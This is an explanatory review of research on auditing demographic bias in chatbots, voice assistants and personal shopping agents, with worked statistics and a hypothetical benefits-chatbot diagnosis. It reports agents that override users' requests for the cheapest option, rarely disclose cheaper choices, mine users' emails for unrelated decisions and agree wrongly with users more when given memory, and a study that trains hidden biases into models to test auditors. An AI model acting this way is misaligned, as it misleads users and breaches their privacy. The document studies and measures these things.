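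The dialect comparison is weakened by its use of unmarked standard English as the counterpart to AAL, since standard English signals a White user less clearly than a White-sounding name does. The researchers also limited answers to yes, no or a number, so the study does not cover differences in tone or explanation.

An audit that uses names as its only cue to race can show how a chatbot responds to names, which matters if the chatbot stores them. It can't show that the chatbot treats Black and White users equally, because real users also reveal their race through their writing and past conversations. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, since gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

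### Six cues and ten kinds of user

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models, one of which (Llama-3.1 8B) was also in Tonneau and colleagues' study. Weeber's team gave the models the user's name or stated identity, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. As further cues to the user's identity, they used earlier conversations, some written by people and some by language models. The ten kinds of user differed in gender, race or age, and the tasks included medical and salary questions, personal disputes and writing about politics.

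Weeber and colleagues found that answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. This is compatible with the figure of 0.66 from Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated changes in the answers rather than the answers themselves. A software engineer will get a higher salary suggestion than a cleaner under almost any cue, so the answers can correlate strongly even when the cues change them in different ways.

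They then made 24 comparisons between groups for each cue. The table shows how many found a significant difference.

| Cue | Significant differences, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 |
| Earlier conversation written by a person | 9 |
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 |

An auditor could report almost no bias or bias nearly everywhere, depending on how the prompt indicates the user's identity. For instance, older users got salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher on average, but only when the prompt stated their age. The models may have associated older age with more work experience.

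Weeber and colleagues consider human-written conversations the most realistic of their cues, because every message after a user's first follows an earlier exchange. They suspect that stated identities exaggerate the differences users normally encounter. People who state their gender may want an answer that takes it into account, so it may be reasonable for a model to give one. However, the researchers used only five conversations for each kind of user and did not control their topics, which may explain some of the nine differences.

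The researchers found no significant differences in the answers to non-binary users when they signaled identity through names, but they did find some when users stated their identity and, less often, when earlier conversations indicated it. No name reliably indicates that someone is non-binary, so the researchers had to use names common to both women and men. An audit that used only names would therefore have missed the gaps for non-binary users, which were some of the clearest.

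### Voice assistants

A voice often reveals the speaker's age and gender, which someone typing can leave out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, tested four models that take speech as input and reply in speech. They used software to read the same requests in young and elderly voices, in male and female voices, and in five accents. In the decision tasks, speakers described their background and asked, for example, whether they were suitable for a job.

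The score below is the average difference in the chance of a "yes" between one group of speakers and the others, regardless of which is higher. For gender, a score of 0.17 means changing the voice changed the answer to about 17% of requests.

| Model | Age | Gender | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.201 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.198 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.169 | 0.156 | 0.073 |
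| Gemini 2.5 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.104 |

Age had the largest effect and accent the smallest in all four models. But like the flip rates for call-centre staff, these scores do not show whether a model favours anyone. OpenAI's forward-minus-reverse method would cancel out differences in opposite directions.

Wu and colleagues also tested how the models respond when a speaker objects to an answer. They chose requests that the models had initially refused for every group, so a test of single answers would have found no bias. The speaker then objected for up to four more turns. Qwen2.5-Omni changed its decision for 88% of older men, 71% of young men and 69% of young women. For GLM-4-Voice, the figures were 95%, 91% and 84%. Older men did best with both models, but without results for older women, it is impossible to say how much of the advantage depends on age alone.

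The voices were artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Real speech also differs in vocabulary, hesitation and background noise, which could make the gaps larger or smaller.

### Financial advice in India

Most of these audits use American categories. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, examined 31,734 answers that GPT-4o gave to requests for financial advice based on invented profiles of Indians. The profiles differed in gender, age, education, employment and location, and some also specified a caste category or one of 777 districts. For each profile, GPT-4o gave advice and estimated the person's wealth, income and savings before and after following it. The table shows the sum of these three estimates, which Mahajan calls total resources, for the profiles that specified neither caste nor district.

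| Total resources | Women | Men | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before advice | 165,400 rupees | 264,700 rupees | 60.1% |
| Mean after advice | 263,600 rupees | 386,900 rupees | 46.8% |
| Median before advice | 25,000 rupees | 27,000 rupees | 8.0% |
| Median after advice | 100,000 rupees | 120,000 rupees | 20.0% |

The gap between the means is much larger than the gap between the medians because a minority of profiles with very high estimates pull the means up. For the typical profile, GPT-4o estimated almost the same starting amount for men and women but a larger gain from its advice for men.

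Men's advantage in mean resources after the advice was smaller, at 7.9%, when the profiles named a district. Mahajan concludes that without a location, GPT-4o relies more on gender to guess how much money someone has. But the people in the district set were also much poorer, with average starting resources of about 23,000 rupees, and they were all the same age. The other profiles ranged from 18 to 70 and had especially large gaps at 70, so age could explain much of the difference. Testing the same ages with and without a district would show whether naming a location narrows the gap.

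Caste also affected the estimates. India classifies some disadvantaged communities as Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, and places everyone else in the General category. Mean resources after the advice were 72,600 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes profiles than for General profiles, and about 113,000 to 114,000 rupees lower for the other two groups. When a profile left caste out, the estimates were close to those for the General category, so GPT-4o seemed to treat users as relatively advantaged by default.

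In a language model's comparison of matched answers, advice to men also had more about investing and starting a business, while advice to women had more about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 of the model's judgements and agreed with 97%. However, simple keyword counts showed little difference in the topics covered, so the evidence comes mainly from the language model.

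The answers given to men and women had an average similarity of 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. This figure is hard to interpret because the dataset has only one answer per profile, so it can't show how similar two answers to the same profile would be. If that similarity were also 0.44, changing the gender would have made no difference to the wording.

Mahajan tests whether the estimates are plausible partly by checking that they follow known inequalities, such as higher wealth among men and General-category households. But this pattern is also the audit's evidence of bias. As with historical bias, the estimates may be accurate for the average woman but wrong for the woman asking. If GPT-4o underestimates her wealth, it may recommend a savings account when she could afford to invest.

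### Where personalisation ends and bias begins

Part of a gap in the answers users get may come from what they ask. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice on saving and investing. The researchers took the requests that didn't mention gender, added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, and sent them to GPT-5.2. This let them separate the effect of who wrote a request from the effect of the gender stated in it.

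The model recommended putting a smaller share in diversified stock funds in response to women's requests than men's, by 0.96 percentage points, regardless of the gender label. A female label lowered the share by another 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the total 1.5-point gap therefore came from what people wrote, and one-third from the model's response to the gender label. A paired test with identical requests would have measured only the 0.54-point effect of the label.

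These differences are small in any one year but can add up. In simulations of people who followed the advice throughout their working lives, wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the advice responded to requests written by men than when it responded to requests written by women. It was higher by a similar amount when the requests came from people who scored well on financial literacy.

The larger part of the gap is easier to defend as personalisation. If someone writes that they worry about losing their savings, a chatbot that recommends something more cautious is responding to what they said. But people who know less about investing may also leave out facts or fail to ask about options that would help them. A chatbot that answers only what users ask would pass a paired test and still give its best advice to people who know what to ask.

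The label effect also has a possible defence. Choukhmane and colleagues note that the model may be using gender as a proxy for something relevant, such as willingness to take risks, or may be repeating a stereotype. Even if gender predicts attitudes to risk, it is a crude guide. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men prefer cautious investments. A chatbot that treated all women as cautious and all men as not would be wrong about 40% of its users, and it could avoid most of those mistakes by asking users what they prefer.

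Race labels had no detectable effect on the investment advice. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that developers may train models to ignore statements such as "I am Black", and that names or dialect could still have an effect.

In other cases, ignoring identity would make advice worse. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in many women, so a chatbot should not always give men and women the same medical answer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge an argument for adapting answers to demographic groups when this makes the answers more useful. But they also note that a name can't reliably reveal who someone is, and that small differences in answers could reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users even if no user notices them.

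The case for calling a difference in answers bias is therefore strongest when the user's identity has no bearing on the right answer, as in the questions that Tonneau and colleagues chose. For example, a worker's race does not determine whether an employer owes overtime pay. When identity is relevant, it also matters whether the user stated it or the chatbot inferred it. A user who says she is a woman can expect medical advice that takes this into account. If a chatbot instead infers her gender from her name and recommends fewer shares, she may never learn why. Choukhmane and colleagues argue that a chatbot should ideally tell users when it makes such an inference, which would let them correct it.

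## Audits of agents that act on a user's personal data

A user can ignore biased salary advice from a chatbot, but an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email and shopping sites, may make the choice itself. An auditor therefore has to examine what the agent buys or books as well as what it writes. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company's personal agents can look for apartments that match a user's preferences. They can also detect a price drop on a television the user bought and start a refund request once the user approves.

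Agents can also have access to much more information about their users. Most audits of chatbots gave the model one sign of identity at a time, such as a name, but an agent with access to an inbox may find a tax return, a job title and a medical bill together. Memory adds more signals over time. ChatGPT once saved memories only when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI explains that since April 2025 it has also compiled them in the background from earlier chats. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a request to correct a person's records will not correct a wrong guess stored in memory.

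Details that an agent remembers about a user can affect tasks where they are irrelevant. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models tests of emotional understanding in which the right answer did not depend on the user. Several of the better models interpreted the scenarios more accurately when the remembered profile described a more advantaged person. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested how often agents wrongly agreed with their users. The failure rate was 19.3% without memory and about 37.5% to 44.9% with it. Memories also changed the settings agents chose when using tools.

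### Thirteen models and 32 users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recommend different purchases to rich and poor users who make the same request. The study asked 13 models to find a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan and a doctoral programme in computer science. Each task had a fixed catalogue of 200 options with fixed prices. Flights cost $91 to $883, and insurance $85 to $1,350 a month.

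The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two values, such as wealthy or financially troubled, and the 32 users covered every combination. The 16 wealthy users therefore had the same mix of the other four attributes as the 16 financially troubled ones. Across about 325,000 trials, the researchers varied the wording of the request and how much the agent could find out about the user.

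In each trial, the agent recommended five options, and the researchers took their average price. They then calculated:

gap = mean recommended price for wealthy users − mean recommended price for poor users

In the main condition, the agent could look up any of the five attributes but did not have to. The table shows the gaps for six of the models and how often each looked up the user's finances.

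| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Looked up finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | 93% |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | 30% |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every task for which they had reliable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest reliable gaps for flights and insurance. The researchers left out five of the 39 combinations of model and task because the model too often named options or prices that were not in the catalogue.

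Small gaps can have different causes. Qwen3.5-2B usually didn't look up the user's finances, so a version that used its tools more reliably might have a larger gap. GPT-5-nano usually did look them up, but this barely affected the flights it recommended. An auditor needs the log of what each agent read to tell these cases apart.

Most of the gap came from higher prices for the wealthy. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended wealthy users flights that cost $85 more and poor users flights that cost $51 less. For insurance, the recommendations cost $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poor ones. The comparison group had only about 200 trials per task, and the $14 reduction could be due to chance.

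### Asking for the cheapest flight

When asked for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option it predicts the user would find comfortable. The agents seldom told users that a cheaper flight was available.

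A numerical limit worked better. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the more capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because an agent that obeys the limit can recommend only flights between $91 and $200, so its gap cannot exceed $109. The limit protects wealthy users from the most expensive recommendations, but the agent may still be using their wealth to choose a flight.

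### Hiding parts of the profile

Privacy settings might let users hide some of this information. The researchers tested this by blocking one attribute at a time. The table shows the monthly insurance gap for three models.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Job hidden | Finances hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | $317 | −$9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | $246 | −$3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $171 | −$14 |

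Hiding the user's job did not help because the agent could still look up the user's finances. Hiding it may have increased the gap by removing information that would have tempered the effect of wealth. For example, an agent that sees that a rich user works for an hourly wage has mixed evidence about that user, but if the job is hidden, it sees only the wealth. The researchers suspect something like this but did not test it.

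Hiding finances almost eliminated the gap, but it would probably work less well for real users. In this experiment, half of the wealthy users and half of the poor ones had senior jobs, so a user's job was unrelated to their wealth. If, with finances hidden, an agent recommended flights costing $100 more to anyone with a senior job, the measured gap would be (0.5 − 0.5) × $100, or zero. If 80% of wealthy users and 20% of poor users had senior jobs, the same agent would produce a gap of (0.8 − 0.2) × $100, or $60, because the job would be a proxy for wealth. An auditor could look for such proxies by hiding finances and comparing users with senior and junior jobs, or by using profiles in which the attributes are related as they are in the population.

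The researchers also replaced the profile with an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. Rich and poor users' emails had the same subject lines but different contents. An email about a tax filing, for instance, mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. When agents could see only the subject lines, no model had a significant gap. When they could open every email, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile.

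Letting an agent open fewer emails sometimes made the gap larger. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $59 when it could open all ten emails, but $248 when it could open only two. The agent chose which emails to open, and in the same test Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials. Limiting the number of emails is therefore a poor safeguard if the agent can choose the most revealing ones.

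### When steering is harmful

A price gap alone does not show that an agent has harmed anyone. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that wealthy people may want more comfortable flights and poorer people may want options they can afford. Evidence of a fault is much clearer when a user asks for the cheapest option and the agent recommends a more expensive one, because the agent has replaced the user's goal with another.

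Critics also object to agents using information outside the context in which the user shared it. Someone who emails an adviser about a pension has not agreed to let an agent use the email to choose a flight. On this view, an agent that does so breaches the user's privacy even if the user likes the flight.

The gap may also harm poorer users. Agents tended to recommend higher-ranked doctoral programmes to richer users, as well as insurance with broader coverage and lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes). A poor user may save on the monthly premium but face a larger bill after an accident. The study measured prices and the kinds of option recommended, so it can't show which users ended up better off. Its users were also invented, and each trial was a single request without long-term memory.

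### Restaurants for different incomes

An auditor can state the same budget for every user to test whether an agent is responding to what each user can afford. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, did this with restaurant recommendations from five models. They tested 320 profiles in 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. The profiles covered every combination of five income levels, eight age groups, two sexes and four levels from local resident to tourist.

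When the models had no list to choose from, about 31% of the restaurant names they produced matched no real venue nearby. The researchers therefore also gave each model a list of 100 real venues per neighbourhood and asked it to choose ten. The venues recommended to the highest income group had 116.8% higher spending per transaction and 36.8% fewer visits than those recommended to the lowest. Tourists got more expensive recommendations than residents with the same income.

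The researchers then repeated the test with the same budget in every request, set high enough that it rarely ruled out a venue. Eight of the 13 previously significant differences between groups remained. The richest users still got recommendations that cost $13.30 more per transaction than those for the poorest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' recommendations also reflected expectations about what different people like. However, a budget is only an upper limit, and a rich user may still prefer to spend more of it. Asking for the cheapest option is a stricter test because it specifies what the user wants.

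These recommendations also affect businesses. On average, a model never recommended 41.5% of the venues on a list to any of the 320 profiles. The same 18.8% of venues were missing from all five models' recommendations, compared with the 2% expected if the models' omissions were independent. A restaurant that one model never recommends may therefore have little chance of being recommended by another, much like the job applicants whom every pymetrics model rejected.

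### Correcting for many tests

Priyanshu and colleagues had 34 usable combinations of model and task, so they could expect some false alarms. If no model steered anyone, about 34 × 0.05, or 1.7, would still have a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if wealth made no difference.)

They handled this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a cut-off of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The table shows invented results for five tests.

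| Rank | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 |

The auditor finds the last row whose p-value is within its cut-off, here the third, and accepts that result and all those above it. Without the correction, the fourth would also have counted as significant. Like the correction in the pymetrics audit, this one limits the expected share of false alarms, in this case to 5%. The wealth gaps in the eight models remained significant after it was applied.

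To calculate each p-value, the researchers matched every wealthy user with the poor user whose other four attributes were the same. If wealth made no difference, each of the 16 price differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. The wealthy user would have the higher price in all 16 pairs only once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. Results this strong can easily remain significant after a correction for 34 tests.

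### An atlas of everyday decisions

Correcting for the number of tests works only if the auditor counts every test, including those that found nothing. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, deliberately searched for biased decisions and did not correct for the number of attempts. They adapted a method from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), which found that agents' choices could differ between groups even when the same model showed little bias in its answers to direct questions. The agents in these tests play members of a group, whereas a personal agent acts for a real user.

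The researchers took 268 activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and paired each one separately with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario that offered two reasonable choices and did not mention the group. It also wrote 20 personas for each group, then made the choice as each persona. The researchers measured bias by subtracting the lowest group's rate of choosing an option from the highest group's.

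In one scenario, a person with a painful rash could book a clinic appointment through an app or telephone a smaller clinic. Ninety percent of Asian personas chose the app, but no Native American or Pacific Islander personas did. In another scenario, only 25% of very conservative personas completed a census form online, while all personas in the other groups did.

If a scenario showed no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could write a replacement up to three times, after seeing the previous result. The chance of at least one false alarm in four attempts at the 5% level is:

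1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

Up to about 149 of the 804 pairings could therefore pass by chance. The actual number is probably lower, because an early check discarded scenarios with small differences. The paper's appendix describes three attempts in all, which would lower that maximum to about 115.

The researchers kept 506 cases, too many for chance to explain them all, but the atlas does not show which ones are false alarms. It also does not show that agents are biased in 63% (506 of 804) of everyday decisions, because the search was designed to find differences and continued when an attempt found none. Alexander and colleagues say that the atlas does not estimate how common bias is. Its cases are best treated as leads for further testing.

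When the researchers ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices followed a broadly similar order in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases. This is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because both models used the personas that GPT-5.4 had written. The instructions for writing them included the question at issue, such as how the person chooses between a digital form and a paper one, so a persona could already contain the answer and another model would only have to follow it. A stronger check would be to have each model write new personas, then run every case once and report how many differences remained.

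### Asking the public what to review

An auditor with hundreds of leads must decide which to investigate first. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair should get priority in a review of AI bias. The participants made 8,010 choices. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Combined, their choices still placed 70 of the 306 cases clearly above or below average priority, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

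Participants gave more weight to decisions with serious consequences and to cases where everyone in a group made the same choice. The size of the difference between groups mattered only for political ideology. The highest-ranked case was about whether to join a conversation while waiting for a job interview, and the lowest was about whether to extend a child's bedtime reading.

Some participants also judged the cases by their own stereotypes. In one case, 80% of female personas and 15% of male personas set off an outdoor siren when a stranger lingered at the door. One participant objected that this made women seem frightened of anyone who rang the bell, while another thought a woman would behave that way. When male personas called their children's caregivers more often than female personas did, a participant doubted the numbers, saying, "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure."

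In 13 of 451 written explanations, participants accepted a difference because it matched a stereotype, and in nine they rejected one because it contradicted a stereotype. These numbers are small, and people's explanations may not be their real reasons. But the responses suggest how a public vote could give low priority to the stereotypes that most people believe. Gender cases ranked lowest overall, and some participants found it believable that non-binary people would avoid others or want more privacy.

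Alexander and colleagues recommend including people from the groups that the cases portray and keeping dissenting views alongside the ranking. They also suggest asking participants whether they would want an agent to make decisions for them based on their race, a question that does not depend on whether a stereotype seems realistic.

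## Tracing a measured gap back to its source

Suppose a city benefits office has a chatbot that asks people about their circumstances and recommends whether to refer them for a hardship grant. Staff make the final decision. The office refers 400 of every 1,000 people who write in English, but only 240 of every 1,000 who write in Spanish. This 16-point gap could have several causes. The chatbot may have learned from too few Spanish cases, or from records that fail to identify eligible Spanish speakers. Fewer Spanish speakers may qualify for the grant. Staff may also reject more of the Spanish speakers whom the chatbot recommends.

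The data alone often can't show which explanation of a gap is right, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well (Jones and Glocker, 2025, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*). An auditor therefore has to change something and see whether it affects the gap, or bring in information from outside the system.

| Suspected source | Test | Expected result if the suspicion is right |
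|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | Add correctly labelled cases from the affected group and retrain | The group's error rate falls |
| Measurement bias | Replace the label and retrain on the same people | The model selects different people, without any new cases |
| Historical bias | Compare the output with the world and with the training data | All three show the same gap |
| A stage of training | Give the same test to the version saved after each stage | The gap widens at one stage |
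| Deployment bias | Compare recommendations with final decisions | The gap widens after people decide |

### What the tests can miss

Before paying for more data, an auditor can estimate how much it would help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, train a model on larger and larger portions of the existing data and fit a curve to each group's error rate:

error rate = α × n^(−β) + δ

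Here n is the number of training examples from the group, α and β describe how the error shrinks as examples accumulate, and δ is the error that remains no matter how many there are. If α is 2, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10, the error rate is 20% with 400 examples, 15% with 1,600 and 12% with 10,000, and it never falls below 10%. If another group's error rate levels off at 4%, more data will not close the last six points of the gap. To close them, the developer would need more information about each person or a different kind of model.

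Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate from a small dataset. The curve also counts errors against the recorded label, so it can look reassuring even when that label is wrong.

Finding wrong labels does not prove that they caused the gap either. Jones and Glocker marked 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on medical images with these labels, and tested them on correct labels. Where a model could not easily tell the two groups apart, as with photographs of men's and women's eyes, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model had to use much the same rule for everyone and most of the labels were still correct. Accuracy in the mislabelled group fell further where the groups were easier to tell apart. The benefits chatbot could easily learn a separate, wrong rule for Spanish speakers, because the language of a message identifies the group.

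Comparing training stages shows when a gap appeared but not why. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that age bias in the hiring decisions of OLMo models worsened during training on example answers and hardly changed afterwards. The same stage also made applicants' qualifications explain more of the decisions, so skipping it would have lost that improvement. To find the cause of a gap, the auditor still has to examine the data used at that stage, as Gadhia and colleagues did when they counted gendered words in OLMo 3's example answers.

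### Diagnosing the benefits chatbot

The auditor draws a random sample of 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Spanish speakers and starts with the logs, which are the easiest evidence to get. The chatbot recommended 420 of the English speakers and 300 of the Spanish speakers. Staff then rejected 20 of the recommended English speakers and 60 of the recommended Spanish speakers, which left 400 and 240. The gap was therefore 12 percentage points before staff saw the cases, and their decisions widened it to 16. Most of the 60 rejections happened on shifts without an interpreter.

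Next, bilingual caseworkers who have not seen the chatbot's recommendations assess all 2,000 people under the grant's rules. They find 420 of the 1,000 English speakers and 380 of the 1,000 Spanish speakers eligible, so 4 points of the chatbot's 12-point gap match a real difference in eligibility. The margin of error is about 4.3 points, so the real difference could be anything from zero to about 8 points. The grant requires a year of payslips, and more of the Spanish speakers work for cash. If the city objects to the difference in eligibility, this part of the gap is historical bias, and the remedy is to change the payslip rule.

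The other 8 points come from the chatbot's mistakes. It recommended 378 of the 420 eligible English speakers, or 90%, but only 250 of the 380 eligible Spanish speakers, or 66%.

The vendor built the chatbot by training a general-purpose language model on 20,000 past cases and then on staff ratings of its replies. The original model, given only the grant's rules, had a gap of 5 points on the same 2,000 people. The gap rose to 12 points after training on past cases and stayed there after training on staff ratings, so the auditor examines the past cases.

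Only 1,000 of them are in Spanish. The label records whether the person received a grant, which 40% of English speakers and 28% of Spanish speakers did. That 12-point gap matches the chatbot's and is three times the gap the caseworkers found. The application form used to exist only in English, and many eligible Spanish speakers never finished it.

The gap now has two possible causes, so the vendor trains the model with and without each repair. The table shows the gap in recommendation rates, in percentage points. The rate for English speakers is 42% in every version.

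| Training cases in Spanish | Label: received a grant | Label: eligible under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 11 | 4 |

Adding Spanish cases while the label is wrong reduces the gap by only 1 point, because most of the new cases repeat the old error. With the new label, the same cases reduce it by 3 points. Changing the label reduces the gap by 5 points if done first and by 7 if done after adding the cases. Averaged over the two orders, measurement bias accounts for about 6 points and representation bias for 2. The vendor should train each version several times, because two models trained on identical data can differ by about a point.

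The auditor also checks whether the chatbot is now recommending the right Spanish speakers, because a 4-point gap would be no improvement if it were not. The repaired version recommends 342 of the 380 who are eligible, or 90%, the same share as for English speakers.

The 16-point gap therefore divides into roughly 6 points from the label, 2 from the shortage of Spanish cases, 4 from staff decisions and 4 from a real difference in eligibility. Repairing the chatbot would narrow the gap by less than the 8 points attributed to the label and the shortage of Spanish cases. The chatbot would then recommend 380 Spanish speakers, and if staff still rejected a fifth of them, 304 would get a referral, compared with 400 English speakers. The gap would be 9.6 points. Staff decisions would account for 5.6 of those points, up from 4, because staff would have more eligible Spanish speakers to turn away.

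### What each kind of access allows

Few auditors could run all these tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its parts and how they connect, without the learned values) and the trained model. The first three can reveal warning signs but can't establish how a system behaves, because developers can build very different models from the same data or with the same procedure.

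Warning signs can still be useful. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's researchers found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led Facebook to reconsider the weights.

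They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning the ability to submit test cases to the trained model and see its answers. An outsider auditing the benefits chatbot could write 500 cases in both English and Spanish. Suppose that in 60 cases only the English version gets a recommendation, and in 20 only the Spanish version does. The gap is 40 out of 500, or 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. If the translations are faithful, differences in eligibility can't explain the gap, and the outsider can conclude that the chatbot treats the same facts differently depending on the language.

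But the outsider could not tell whether the label or the shortage of Spanish cases caused the gap, since separating them requires retraining with the original data and procedure. The outsider also could not detect the 4 points that staff added, which appear only in the office's logs. Even full access to the model would not reveal how many Spanish speakers were eligible, because that number came from the caseworkers' separate assessment.

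Black-box tests also can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, which can matter in court. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption decides who has to produce the evidence. Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 5 points. The outside auditor's estimate runs from 4.6 to 11.4 points, which doesn't quite prove a violation, so the chatbot passes if the law presumes that it complies. It fails if the law presumes a violation, because the city would then have to prove compliance and this estimate doesn't.

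### Systems assembled from several suppliers

The diagnosis is easier in the benefits example because there is only one vendor. Hiring systems often combine products from several companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulations on such systems in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They argue that a program that reads résumés, another that ranks applicants and an employer's cut-off can discriminate when combined, even if each appears unbiased on its own.

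Suppose a résumé-reading program misreads 10% of men's résumés and 10% of women's, so it passes a test of accuracy by sex. On men's résumés it usually loses a job title, while on women's it usually loses the dates around a career break. A second program, which ranks the applicants, ignores titles but penalises missing dates. It passes its supplier's test because that test uses correctly read résumés. Together, the two programs penalise about a tenth of the women and hardly any of the men. Replacing either program could remove the gap, so the gap can't be attributed to just one of them.

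In practice, each supplier can see only its own product, and may protect it as a trade secret. The employer chooses the cut-off but can't inspect the programs. New York's Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, even though vendors can decline to take part in an audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that even after someone has found the fault, the employer may be legally responsible for a model that only the vendor can change.

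They recommend testing the components separately and together, and recording which software version and cut-off produced each decision. They also want contracts to specify who must repair what, and who pays. They draw on literature and legal texts, so they can explain how responsibility can get lost but not measure how often this happens. They argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the parties cooperated. That seems too pessimistic if suppliers would give an independent auditor a working copy of the combined system, but current laws rarely give suppliers a reason to do so.

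### Testing auditors with planted biases

An auditor's diagnosis may be wrong, and it is hard to check because nobody knows the true answer for most real systems. Researchers can create a known answer by deliberately training a bias into a model, then asking an auditor to find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, using multiple-choice medical questions and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They produced 163 models, each with one of three biases.

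| Planted bias | Models | Biased answers whose reasoning used the bias | Auditor's average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% | 3.1 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnoses for women | 59 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28 | 43 | 9% | 4.1 |

A model with the race or age bias counted only if it gave the biased answer in at least 60% of cases involving the relevant kind of patient and at most 30% of other cases. For the gender bias, the limits were 75% and 5%.

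The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. It began with ten of the biased model's answers, three of which involved the relevant kind of patient. Wang and colleagues matched the accuracy across the different kinds of example so that the auditor couldn't find the bias by looking at the wrong answers. The auditor then had up to 15 turns to question the biased model, and could use its own medical cases, before describing any bias it had found. A third language model compared this description with the true one and scored it from 1 to 5.

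The auditor scored highest on race and lowest on age. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning revealed the bias. This is a weakness, because the hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions.

The auditor also stopped early, using an average of 3.4 turns even though the instructions encouraged it to use most of its 15. Suppose a model recommends aggressive treatment for 70% of young patients and 30% of older ones. A single pair of cases that differ only in age will show the expected difference about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), so the auditor would need several pairs to check age alone. It could have tested seven pairs in 15 turns, but 3.4 turns left room for fewer than two.

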